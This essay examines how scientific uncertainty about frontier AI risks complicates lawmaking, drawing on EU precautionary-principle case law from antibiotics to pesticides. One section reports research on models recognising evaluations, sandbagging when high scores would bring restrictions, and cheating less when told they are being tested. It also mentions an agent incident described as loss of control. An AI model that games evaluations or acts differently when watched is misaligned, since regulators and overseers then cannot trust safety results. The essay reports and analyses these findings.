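# Scientific uncertainty about frontier AI risks and how laws are written to deal with it

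## What is not known about frontier model risks, and why this makes laws hard to write

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can do many different tasks well, such as writing software, answering scientific questions and operating a computer. The European Union and some American states, including California and New York, have passed laws that place duties on companies that develop frontier models. The laws address harms that these models might cause or help people cause, including attacks on computer systems, biological weapons, and AI systems that operate outside anyone's control. Legislators have had to write these duties even though scientists disagree about how likely the harms are, how large they would be and how they would come about.

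*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of the evidence. Over 100 experts contributed to it, some of them nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, and it contains no policy recommendations. Its working definition of frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI is too loose for a statute, and each law uses its own definition.

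### Four states of knowledge

Article 3(2) of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, which gives an expected loss, but any method requires someone to estimate both, at least roughly. The economist Frank Knight pointed out in 1921 that this is often impossible. He used the word "risk" only for cases where people can measure the probability, and called the rest "uncertainty".

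Andy Stirling, who studies how scientists advise governments, extended Knight's distinction in *Keep it complex*, a 2010 article in *Nature*. He describes four states of incomplete knowledge, depending on whether experts have a good understanding of the possible outcomes, their probabilities, both or neither.

**Risk** is the state in which people know the possible outcomes and can estimate how likely each one is. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study in which models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. With that many cases, researchers can count the bad answers and estimate how often they will occur.

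Under **uncertainty**, people can describe an outcome but don't know its probability. For example, a novice might release a dangerous pathogen with a chatbot's help, but there is no record of past cases from which to calculate how often this would happen.

**Ambiguity** arises when experts disagree about how to frame the options or the harms. For example, a model that finds security flaws in software can help defenders patch them and attackers exploit them. One expert might ask whether the model is safe, while another asks whether it adds to the risk from tools attackers already have, called marginal risk. The two could give a minister opposite advice even if they agreed on every test score.

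**Ignorance** means that people do not know what they do not know. Stirling's examples include seemingly inert chemicals that turned out to damage the ozone layer. An AI example has to come from the past, because a harm that somebody can already name no longer belongs in this category. In one benign case, language models abruptly became better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, though one might have expected them to improve gradually as they grew. A dangerous skill could presumably arise in the same way.

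Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that this last state is the central difficulty with frontier AI. They compare it with drug regulation. An official who worries that a new drug will damage the liver knows what liver damage looks like and roughly what it costs. The official doesn't know the probability of damage at a given dose, but trials can supply it. Nobody can list everything that might go wrong with frontier AI, so analysts have no complete set of events to assign probabilities to. This argument seems strongest for harms that no one has imagined yet. An AI-assisted pathogen, by contrast, is a case of uncertainty, and a legislature can at least name it in a statute.

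### Why tests leave doubt

People who disagree about "AI risk" may be disagreeing about any of five questions: what a model can do, whether its test results hold in real-world use, how harm would come about, how large the harm would be, and what future models will do. Evidence that settles one of these questions can leave the others unanswered.

Developers use evaluations to test what a model can do or tends to do. A test that reveals a skill is strong evidence that the model has it. A test that reveals nothing is much weaker evidence that the skill is absent, because the result depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full capability by varying the prompts, attaching software tools or allowing more computing time. Bengio and colleagues note that outside parties have reportedly used such tools to draw stronger hacking skills from some models than tests before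 release had measured. A test can also overstate a model's skill if the training data contained the test questions, because the score then partly reflects memory.

Test results can also differ from what happens when people use a model. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The retrained models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about the same on standard benchmarks as the original models. In another study, experienced programmers believed that an AI tool was speeding them up when it was slowing them down by 19% on complex tasks. This matters for harmful uses too, because much of the concern about weapons is about uplift, meaning how much better people perform a harmful task with a model than with the tools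 they already had. A model's score when it works alone does not measure uplift.

Another difficulty, which has grown quickly, is that models increasingly write in their reasoning that the current task is probably a test, and their behaviour sometimes changes accordingly. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions, a pattern known as sandbagging. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found that test recognition rises with each generation of models. Models can detect even simulations that OpenAI builds from real, anonymised conversations, through inconsistencies in the simulated replies of software tools. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no test recognition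 to nearly the American level within a few months.

Testers could correct for test recognition if it always pushed results in the same direction, but recent evidence suggests that it does not. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six OpenAI models in safety tests and in comparable real use. On a test of whether they respect warnings, all six did worse than in real use, although one might expect models to behave better under examination. The gap was between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to the figures that Infobae gives. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but the objective it inferred did. A model succeeded 61.3% of the time when its reasoning identified the right objective, respecting warnings, and 22.8% of the time when it settled on the opposite one, resisting malicious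 instructions planted in the material.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, got a different result with an Anthropic model. In a task that tempts a model to cheat, Fable 5.2 took the improper shortcut in 34% of runs. After the addition of one line to the prompt stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, had barely moved, from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and its author calls it very tentative. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison has limits as well, since they could match tests to real situations only approximately. Still, if both results hold up, a regulator who reads a safety score cannot tell whether to adjust it upwards or downwards, and the answer may change with the next model.

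### Path, size and future models

Even if a test established what a model can do, whether that capability led to harm would depend on other factors. For cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. For biological weapons, some experts argue that a novice with good instructions still faces serious obstacles in obtaining materials and carrying out the procedures. Loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it, would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity.

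Scientific summaries of frontier AI risks can become outdated within months. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. By September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face, Bengio was saying that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and a permissive environment had come together in a real system, according to ABC Color's *El jaqueo de OpenAI a Hugging Face refleja pérdida de control* (2026). The incident was far smaller than the scenarios in the February assessment, in which people could regain control only at extreme cost or not at all.

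Estimates of how large the harm could be vary even more. Some experts regard human extinction through loss of control as plausible. Others expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Carpenter and colleagues suggest borrowing a technique from the American government's terrorism risk insurance programme, which gives insurers a detailed fictional attack, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and requires them to estimate what they would have to pay. For AI, one team would write such scenarios and a separate team of underwriters would estimate their probabilities and losses, repeating the process many times. This could show that some fears are exaggerated and that other risks have been neglected. The results would still be guesses, though disciplined ones,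 and the proposal's supporters accept that deep ambiguity would remain.

Laws also have to cover models that do not exist yet. Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for 2030, developed with the OECD, which range from stagnation to a sharp acceleration, and they find little agreement among experts on which is most likely. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction.

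### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, because AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The July 2026 *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states more bluntly that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed.

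Waiting to regulate frontier AI produces knowledge about its risks only if somebody collects it, and AI companies hold much of the relevant information. They know what data they used, what went wrong during development and how their models did on internal tests, and they keep much of this private. A government can therefore take a middle course and pass a law whose main purpose is to generate evidence, by requiring tests, disclosure or incident reports. Such a law is less of a burden than a ban if the danger proves imaginary, but it also does less to stop the danger if it is real.

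### An example with numbers

Suppose that a certain kind of AI accident would cost 100 billion euros, and that experts place its yearly probability somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. A proposed rule would remove the risk completely and would cost 200 million euros a year. The rule pays for itself when

probability × €100 billion > €200 million,

that is, when the yearly probability exceeds 0.2%.

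| Yearly probability | Expected loss per year | Net effect of the rule per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) | €10 million | −€190 million |
| 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) | €100 million | −€100 million |
| 1 in 500 (0.2%) | €200 million | 0 |
| 1 in 100 (1%) | €1 billion | +€800 million |

The break-even point lies inside the range, so an opponent and a supporter of the rule can both cite respectable science without making a mistake.

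Taking the middle of the range does not help, because there is more than one way to calculate it. The ordinary average of the two ends is 0.505%, which makes the expected loss 505 million euros and the rule well worth its cost. The geometric mean, a natural choice when estimates differ by factors of ten, is 0.1%, and then the rule wastes 100 million a year. The STEPS Centre's *Politics in the language of uncertainty* warns that simple probabilities can come out very differently under different assumptions, so interested parties have a strong incentive to pick the assumptions that yield the number they want.

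Experience would narrow the range of estimates only slowly, because a decade without an accident is likely under both the higher and the lower estimates. If the yearly probability of an accident is 1%, the chance of ten years without one is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%. If the yearly probability is 0.01%, the chance is 99.9%.

The example is also kinder than reality, since it fixes the size of the harm. Carpenter and colleagues start from a model that insurers use, in which the total loss up to time *t* is

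X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t).

Here N(t) is the number of events so far and each Z is the loss from one event. If the size of the losses does not depend on when the events happen, the expected yearly loss is the average number of events per year multiplied by the average Z. Both averages may be in dispute. If the harm is 10 billion euros, the break-even probability rises to 2%, which is above the whole range, so the rule always costs more than the expected loss it prevents. The break-even probability drops to 0.02% if the harm is 1,000 billion euros, and the rule is then worth its cost across almost the whole range. A rule that removed only half of the risk would need twice the probability to break even.

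Disagreement on this scale is common in older fields too. Stirling looked at 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies, one of the most mature areas of quantitative risk assessment. Many of the studies gave tiny margins of error or none. Together, their results spread over many orders of magnitude and could support almost any ranking of the technologies. He concludes that scientific advisers should set out several answers, each with its assumptions, rather than negotiate a single one. That seems right as advice to a minister, but it is less useful for drafting a statute, because a developer cannot comply with several answers at once.

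### What this does to a statute

EU courts apply the principle of legal certainty throughout EU law. Under this principle, a legal provision must be clear and precise enough for people to know what it requires of them. American courts similarly strike down penal laws that are too vague for an ordinary person to follow. Unsettled science makes it hard to give people this certainty, even with precise wording. For example, a legislature could prohibit developers from releasing any model whose yearly probability of causing a catastrophe exceeds 0.2%, but no developer could determine whether its model complied.

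Drafters can deal with this in two broad ways, which lawyers call rules and standards. A rule fixes its content in advance, like a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a safe speed, leaves the content to whoever applies it later. The best-known rule for frontier models is based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate this number before training begins, so the rule provides certainty. However, it relies on a proxy threshold, which uses a measurable quantity to stand in for a danger nobody can measure, and that quantity can become a less accurate guide to the danger over time. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers now improve models by using more computation when the model answers a question, which a training compute threshold does not capture.

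A standard such as "reasonable care" or "acceptable risk" holds up better than a specific rule as the technology changes. Major legislation typically takes years, while the best systems improve from month to month, so a rule can be out of date on the day it takes effect. But a standard's meaning can stay unsettled for its first years, and developers may learn what it required only when a regulator or a court decides, possibly after an accident.

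Drafters also choose between process duties and substantive duties. A process duty requires a developer to follow certain steps, such as running tests, documenting the results and reporting incidents. A substantive duty limits what the developer may do or release. Process duties are attractive under uncertainty because a legislature can require a test without knowing what the result will be. But a developer can complete every step and still release something dangerous, especially if its tests fail to bring out the model's full capabilities or if the model can distinguish them from real use. Process duties also still need a standard for deciding whether the testing was adequate. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, with procedures for handling more capable models. Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on how well such practices work, and no established way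 to check before release a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

A law can go wrong by regulating something harmless or by missing something harmful, and reducing one error usually increases the other. For instance, broad restrictions on models that find software flaws would hinder some attackers, but also the defenders who need to patch those flaws. One of the main disagreements over SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, was how much evidence a legislature should have before it risks regulating something harmless to avoid missing something harmful.

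Stirling mentions minimising regret as one decision rule for cases without reliable probabilities. In the example, if the legislature adopts the measure and the probability is at the bottom of the range, it wastes 190 million euros a year. If it declines and the probability is at the top, society is 800 million a year worse off than it would have been with the measure. The larger regret comes from inaction, so under this rule the legislature should act. But if the top of the range were 0.3% instead of 1%, the regret from inaction would shrink to 100 million, and the legislature should decline. The rule doesn't require a single best estimate, but it gives great weight to whichever expert supplied the most extreme one.

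The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Here the evidence is compatible with a probability of 0.01% and with one of 1%, so a regulator could not prove that the probability is above 0.2%, and a developer could not prove that it is below. There is a good argument for placing the burden on developers, because they know most about their models and can run the tests. But a test that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, so a strict version of that burden could amount to a ban that no legislature openly voted for. The oldest intermediate arrangement in European law is the precautionary principle, which lets authorities take protective measures against a serious risk before it is scientifically proven.

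## The precautionary principle in EU courts, from antibiotics to pesticides

The precautionary principle came into EU law through environmental policy. Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) lists it among the foundations of that policy, together with prevention, repairing damage at its source and making the polluter pay. The treaty does not define the principle, and most of the principle's content comes from guidelines that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in 2000, and from court judgments about food, medicines and pesticides.

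The EU's courts were applying the precautionary principle outside environmental policy before those guidelines existed. In 1996 the Commission banned exports of British beef because scientists suspected that mad cow disease could pass to people. The United Kingdom challenged the ban, and in May 1998 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld it. The judges held that the EU's institutions may act on a risk to human health whose existence or extent is uncertain, before its reality and seriousness are fully apparent. They cited the treaty's environment chapter in support, because its aims include protecting human health, although the beef ban was an agricultural policy measure.

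### The Commission's conditions

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out the guidelines, partly to stop governments from using precaution as a disguise for protecting their own industries. The guidelines are not legislation, but the courts have since used them to judge the Commission's conduct.

An authority can invoke the principle only after someone has identified a potentially dangerous effect and a scientific evaluation, as complete as possible, has failed to determine the risk with sufficient certainty. Whether to act is then a political decision about how much risk society should accept. The authority may decide to do nothing, or only to fund research. The Commission sets six conditions for any protective measures.

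| Condition | What the authority has to do |
|---|---|
| Proportionality | Fit the measure to the chosen level of protection, without aiming at zero risk. A total ban is sometimes excessive and sometimes the only possible response. |
| Non-discrimination | Treat comparable situations alike. |
| Consistency | Keep the measure similar in scope and kind to those in equivalent fields where all the data exist. |
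| Costs and benefits | Compare action with inaction, in the short and long term, including effects that have no price. Health takes precedence over economic considerations. |
| Review | Keep the measure only while the science is inconclusive and the risk is too high to accept, and re-examine it as knowledge grows. |
| Evidence | Be able to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence. |

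The last condition concerns the burden of proof. Medicines, pesticides and food additives need approval before sale, so the law treats them as dangerous until their makers have done the scientific work to show otherwise. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the official summary of the guidelines, explains that for most other products, consumers and their associations have to demonstrate the danger. The Commission accepts that a particular precautionary measure may move the burden to the producer, but it refuses to make this a general rule. The Wingspread statement, which a meeting of environmentalists adopted in 1998, goes further and puts the burden on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity.

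In 2002 the EU wrote the precautionary principle into its food law. Under Article 7 of Regulation 178/2002, when an assessment of the available information identifies a possible harmful effect on health but scientific uncertainty persists, authorities may take provisional measures until they have the information for a fuller assessment. They must keep the measures proportionate, restrict trade no more than necessary, and review the measures within a reasonable time.

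The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a similar provision in its Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement), which covers food safety and the health of animals and plants. Members normally need scientific evidence for a measure that restricts trade on these grounds, but Article 5.7 lets them act provisionally on the information they have when the relevant evidence is insufficient. They must then seek the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable period. The European Commission reads "provisional" as describing the state of knowledge and setting no time limit, so on its reading a measure can last as long as the science is unsettled. This is sensible when research is slow, but it gives a government that favors its ban little reason to speed up the research.

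### An antibiotic in animal feed

*Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99) is the leading judgment on how much evidence a precautionary measure needs. The Court of First Instance, the lower of the EU's two main courts and now called the General Court, delivered it on 11 September 2002.

For many years farmers had added very low doses of antibiotics to feed to make animals gain weight faster. One of these antibiotics, virginiamycin, belongs to the streptogramins, a family of drugs also used to treat people. Since the 1970s many scientists had argued that bacteria in the animals would become resistant, that the resistance would pass to humans, mostly through food, and that doctors would then lose drugs they needed for dangerous infections. According to the court's press release, published in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds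 ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), the World Health Organization and other expert bodies recommended in 1997 and 1998 that farmers stop the practice, either at once or gradually. Nobody had proved the link between antibiotics in feed and resistance in humans.

*The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) describes how Denmark acted first in the dispute, banning virginiamycin in feed on its own territory. Its Veterinary Laboratory had warned that bacteria resistant to virginiamycin could also resist other streptogramins and that this resistance could reach people. The laboratory acknowledged that there was no acute threat, because Danish doctors were not yet using streptogramins, but it was concerned that they might need these drugs later.

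The Commission asked the Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition (SCAN), the EU's expert committee on feed, for an opinion. In July 1998 SCAN answered that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. It added that a full risk assessment was impossible without figures on how much resistance passed from livestock. A few days later Denmark submitted a study on live rats that provided new evidence that resistance could transfer. SCAN replied only that the study brought no new information.

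The Council, which represents the national governments, went against this advice. On 17 December 1998 it banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics from feed, left four more on the market, and described the ban as an interim measure that it could reconsider after further research. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, and Alpharma, which made bacitracin zinc, another of the banned drugs, asked the court to annul the ban. They argued that the Council had pursued an unrealistic goal of zero risk and had followed political expediency instead of science. Both also asked the court to suspend the ban while the case was pending. The president of the Court of First Instance (1999) refused, ruling that economic interests could not outweigh the need to protect public health. Both companies lost the main case three years later.

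### How much evidence is enough

The court held that, to justify a preventive measure, an authority needs enough scientific indications to conclude that the product poses a risk. The court did not require conclusive evidence that the risk was real or that its consequences would be serious, but an authority cannot act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, a guess with no scientific work behind it.

The judges said that a risk involves some probability of harm but did not say how high that probability had to be. A numerical threshold would have been useless in this case, since SCAN had explained that the figures did not exist. The Council instead relied on three studies that pointed to a link between virginiamycin in feed and resistance in humans. The court weighed these together with how serious the loss of the drugs would be and held that the Council did not have to wait for further research,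 since the principle would serve no purpose if authorities had to wait until the harm occurred.

This test covers uncertainty but not ignorance, in Stirling's terms. An authority cannot assess a harm that nobody has identified, so it cannot use the principle to act against the unimagined dangers that Carpenter and colleagues regard as the central difficulty with frontier AI.

### Experts, politicians and judges

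The court divided the authority's work into a scientific step and a political one. For the first, the authority must turn to experts whose advice meets standards of excellence, independence and transparency, and who use the best available data and the most recent international research. If the data do not allow a full assessment, the experts must make it as thorough as they can given the urgency. Politicians then decide how much risk society should accept and whether the product exceeds that level.

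The court applied these requirements to the rat experiment. It held that SCAN's short reply did not count as a scientific opinion, because SCAN had not followed its own rules of procedure and had given no reasons. Another committee's advice to the Commission could not replace SCAN's, because that committee was not independent and did not publish its analysis. The Council could therefore use the experiment only in exceptional circumstances. The court found that these existed, because SCAN's earlier opinion, the Danish data and Pfizer's own comments had given the institutions enough information to take the study into account. In Alpharma's case, the Commission had not asked for an opinion on bacitracin zinc. The court accepted that the institutions could reason from what they knew about other antibiotics and exclude every product that doctors also used in people. The requirement to consult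 experts is strict in principle, but the court allowed the authorities considerable discretion in both cases.

SCAN's advice did not bind the Council. The judges noted that scientists have scientific legitimacy but no democratic legitimacy or political responsibility. An authority that departs from an expert opinion must still explain why, with reasons of a scientific level at least equal to that of the opinion. The Council met this standard largely by drawing a different conclusion from SCAN's own analysis. It could do so because much of the disagreement was about what to do while the figures were missing, and more expertise in microbiology would not have settled that.

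Judges check that the authority followed the proper procedure and look for a manifest error, meaning a mistake plain enough to make its assessment implausible. They do not decide which scientists are right. Pfizer's factual arguments all failed under this review. The company said Danish hospitals had successfully treated the infections in question, but the court answered that resistance was a worldwide problem and the institutions had to assess it for the whole Community. Pfizer suggested that new antibiotics could replace the streptogramins, but the court thought it legitimate to keep as many antibiotics as possible. Pfizer also argued that only patients with weak immune systems caught such infections, and the court replied that protecting those patients was a valid aim. Because resistance is practically irreversible, the court found caution justified even though doctors rarely used these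 drugs.

Under this kind of review, two opposite decisions can both be lawful. In the numerical example above, the experts' estimates fell on both sides of the break-even point. A court that followed *Pfizer* would probably uphold a decision to adopt the rule, provided the estimates had real scientific support. It would probably also uphold a decision not to adopt it, because neither choice would be a manifest error.

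Segnana defends the court's approach by arguing that scientists are not the right people to decide which risks a society should accept. That seems correct, but it means that a judgment like this one can show that the Council reasoned properly without settling whether the feared harm would have occurred. The ban was described as an interim measure, but it remained in place, and in 2006 the EU ended the use of the remaining antibiotic growth promoters.

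### When precaution is not enough

Authorities have had less success reopening earlier approvals without new evidence. Later in 2002, in *Artegodan* (T-74/00), the Court of First Instance annulled the Commission's withdrawal of several anti-obesity drugs. The court held that the Commission lacked the power to order the withdrawal, and that a change in the consensus about how well the drugs worked could not alone justify it. The court described precaution as a general principle of EU law that protects public health, safety and the environment. It also held that doubts about an approved drug must rest on new and solid evidence, though that evidence need not be conclusive.

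The Court of Justice took a similar approach to genetically modified maize in 2017, in *Fidenato* (C-111/16). The EU had authorised a variety called MON 810 in 1998. In 2013 Italy asked the Commission for emergency measures against it, citing new research, and banned its cultivation that July. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's expert body on food risks, later found nothing in the research to support such measures. Giorgio Fidenato, an Italian farmer, planted the maize despite the ban and faced criminal proceedings.

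EU law on genetically modified food allows emergency measures only where it is evident that an approved product is likely to pose a serious risk to health or the environment. Under Article 7 of Regulation 178/2002, a possible harmful effect is enough, and an Italian court asked whether Italy could rely on that article instead. The Court of Justice said it could not. Genetically modified products go through a full scientific assessment before they reach the market, so the legislature had reason to require stronger evidence for emergency action. A government may not use the precautionary principle to relax a specific condition in a statute. The evidence needed for precautionary measures therefore depends heavily on the statute's wording.

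### The insecticides and the bees

The regulator has an easier task under the pesticide law, as Bayer and Syngenta found when they challenged restrictions on three neonicotinoids, a class of insecticide. The EU had approved each substance for a ten-year term, but Article 21 of Regulation 1107/2009 allows the Commission to review an approval early if new scientific and technical knowledge suggests that the substance no longer meets the criteria.

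*Court Upholds Restrictions on Neonicotinoids* (Bozzini and Stokes, 2018) describes the evidence that set off the review. In one 2012 study, a dose of thiamethoxam too small to kill honeybees made it harder for them to find their way back to the hive. In another, bumblebee colonies exposed to imidacloprid grew more slowly than untreated colonies and produced 85% fewer new queens. A third study found that bees foraged less after non-lethal doses of imidacloprid or clothianidin. The Commission also had monitoring data from national authorities. In 2013 it banned the use of the three substances on crops that attract bees, such as maize, oilseed rape and sunflowers, with exceptions for greenhouses and for some treatments after flowering.

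The companies argued that these studies contained nothing new. The General Court disagreed in its judgment of 17 May 2018 (T-429/13 and T-451/13), because the researchers had used innovative methods and had published after the companies submitted their original applications. The companies also complained that EFSA had too little time. It had between five and eight months, depending on when the count starts, and finished before new guidance on testing was available. The companies said this haste led EFSA to the facile conclusion that it could not exclude certain risks. The court replied that waiting for the guidance would have delayed the Commission in learning, even roughly, how large the risk was.

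Bozzini and Stokes accept that most of this follows earlier case law, but they object to how sharply the court separates scientific assessment from political choice. Whoever sets the deadline also decides which studies the experts can consider. This criticism is convincing, and it would be stronger for frontier AI, where a new generation of models can arrive within a few months of the last.

Bayer appealed and lost in May 2021 (C-499/18 P). Its spokesperson told Insurance Journal (2021) that the Commission now had "almost carte blanche" to reopen approvals on the slightest evidence, even if it was not new scientific data. That overstates what happened in this case, where three peer-reviewed studies had prompted the review and EFSA then re-examined the older data as well. But the Commission does need much less evidence to start a review than to prove harm.

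### What counts as weighing the consequences

On the same day in 2018 the General Court decided BASF's challenge to restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil (*BASF Agro*, T-584/13). This time the company won on the main point by using the precautionary principle against the Commission, which had limited fipronil to greenhouse crops and to the seeds of certain vegetables harvested before flowering without first comparing the consequences of acting with those of not acting. New Food's *Bayer assessing legal options after EU court upholds neonicotinoid restrictions* quotes the court's conclusion that by this failure "the Commission breached the precautionary principle".

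The court annulled the restrictions only in part. Agence Europe's *General Court stresses principle of precaution to justify restrictions on use of neonicotinoids* reports that a ban on marketing treated seeds survived because BASF did not sell such seeds itself, so the ban did not directly concern it. The judgment also changed little for farmers because, according to Agri-Pulse's *European court backs neonicotinoid restrictions*, BASF had already decided not to renew the registration of fipronil as a seed treatment.

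Bayer and Syngenta had made the same complaint about a missing impact assessment, but the court rejected theirs. It held that the guidelines of 2000 require neither a formal written report nor precise calculations, which are mostly impossible when the relevant quantities are unknown. It was enough that the Commission had acquainted itself with the positive and negative effects, economic and otherwise. Several member states had already suspended some uses of the neonicotinoids, and none had reported damage to productivity or the environment, so the court allowed the Commission to infer that any damage was insignificant.

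One of the companies objected that people who do not look will not find anything. Bozzini and Stokes report the exchange without taking a side, but the objection seems sound, because the absence of reports is weak evidence unless somebody was responsible for collecting them. Together, the two judgments set a low standard. An authority must have considered the costs of acting and of not acting, but it can do so quite roughly. Since 2017, the Commission's internal guidance has set a higher standard, a proportionate impact assessment for every decision that invokes the principle.

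Environmental groups also use the case law to challenge decisions that they think protect too little. In 2021 the Commission renewed the approval of cypermethrin, an insecticide, although EFSA had identified critical areas of concern. The campaign group PAN Europe asked the Commission to review the renewal, and went to court when it refused. On 18 December 2025 the Court of Justice annulled the refusal (C-316/24 P). According to PAN Europe (2026), which was describing its own victory, the court found that the Commission had lacked a solid and complete risk assessment and had relied on unrealistic safeguards that EFSA had never validated. The outcome complements *Pfizer*, where an authority had been stricter than its experts and could give adequate reasons.

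The scope of such challenges is disputed. *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* argues that the EU courts have in effect asked whether a risk exceeds a quantitative threshold, and that this approach is legally defensible but too narrow to capture the principle's purpose. A quantitative threshold suits pesticides better than most technologies, because regulators can compare the dose that bees receive with the dose that harms them.

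### Does the principle forbid everything?

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version of the precautionary principle is paralysing. This version requires governments to regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. If it rules out every course of action that might cause serious harm, it gives no guidance, because both regulating and doing nothing might cause serious harm. Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this because they concentrate on some risks, especially vivid or unfamiliar ones, and overlook others.

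If the precautionary principle made every possible harm a reason to stop, an authority would have no permitted option, because restrictions can cause harm too. In the antibiotics case, a ban might leave more animals ill, since low doses in feed are said to prevent some diseases. Farmers who lose one insecticide may turn to another that is worse for bees. Delaying a capable AI model might likewise hold back medical research.

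Defenders of the principle reply with a bounded version, under which an authority may take proportionate measures against an activity if it might cause harm above a certain severity and the evidence for that harm meets a certain standard. The harm threshold excludes minor side effects. The evidence threshold excludes speculation about both the activity and the remedy, as the "purely hypothetical" test does in EU law. The principle then permits many options instead of ruling out all of them. Proportionality limits the measure itself. Daniel Steel (2015), in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, adds a consistency requirement that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also rule it out. The virginiamycin ban meets this requirement if the worst it could plausibly cause was some additional disease in farm animals, while continued use threatened drugs that might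 save human lives.

EU law has a further defence against the objection that the principle forbids every option, because the courts mostly apply it as permission for authorities to act. Sunstein largely accepts such weak versions but regards them as close to truisms. The bounded version has more content, but that content depends on thresholds that somebody has to choose. It also can't settle cases where both courses of action exceed the thresholds. If there were good evidence that an AI model could help some people make a pathogen and help others make the vaccine, an authority would need another method to compare the two effects. For catastrophes whose probability is unknown, Sunstein himself allows a special rule based on the worst outcome of each option, an idea that returns in the dispute over California's SB 1047.

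The philosopher Martin Peterson made a more formal objection in 2006. He set out to prove that no rule for choosing between actions can satisfy both the precautionary principle and a few other reasonable requirements. One of these, which he calls the Archimedean condition, is roughly that for any worsening in ordinary outcomes, some reduction in the chance of a catastrophe would exactly balance it. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* replies that Peterson's treatment of uncertainty is not general enough, that catastrophes and ordinary losses may not be comparable in the way the Archimedean condition assumes, and that he has not stated the principle adequately. It conjectures, but does not prove, that the principle can be a coherent decision rule. EU courts do not need such a proof, because they do not use the principle to select the best option.

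### The principle and the AI Act

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does not name the precautionary principle in its articles or recitals. By contrast, Article 1 of Regulation 1107/2009 states that the principle underpins the regulation's provisions on pesticides. The AI Act's main legal basis is Article 114 TFEU, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that the internal market works better. Article 16 TFEU, on personal data, is also a basis for some of the Act's rules on biometric identification.

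The precautionary principle can apply to laws with an internal market basis. The pesticide regulation and Regulation 178/2002 are both based partly on the earlier version of Article 114. Article 114(3) requires the Commission's proposals on health, safety, the environment and consumer protection to aim at a high level of protection and take account of new scientific facts. In *Artegodan*, the court treated precaution as a general principle, which applies even where a statute does not mention it. The principle can also bind the legislature. In *Blaise* (C-616/17, 2019), the Court of Justice derived duties from it for the drafting of the pesticide regulation, which the Court upheld. *Fact or Fiction* examines those duties. A court could therefore use the principle to interpret the AI Act, most easily where the harm is to health or safety. It is less clear that the principle covers discrimination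 or the manipulation of elections, because the courts developed it for physical and environmental harms.

Some legal scholars read the AI Act as a mixture of precaution and proportionality. On this view, the prohibitions in Article 5, such as the ban on social scoring, apply the precautionary principle without naming it, while the duties for high-risk systems resemble the engineering rule that a company should reduce a risk until the effort of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), instead traced much of the Commission's draft to product safety law from the 1980s. The prohibitions are not the best evidence for the precautionary reading, because legislators banned social scoring on the grounds that they understood it well enough to reject it, rather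 than because scientists were unsure of its effects.

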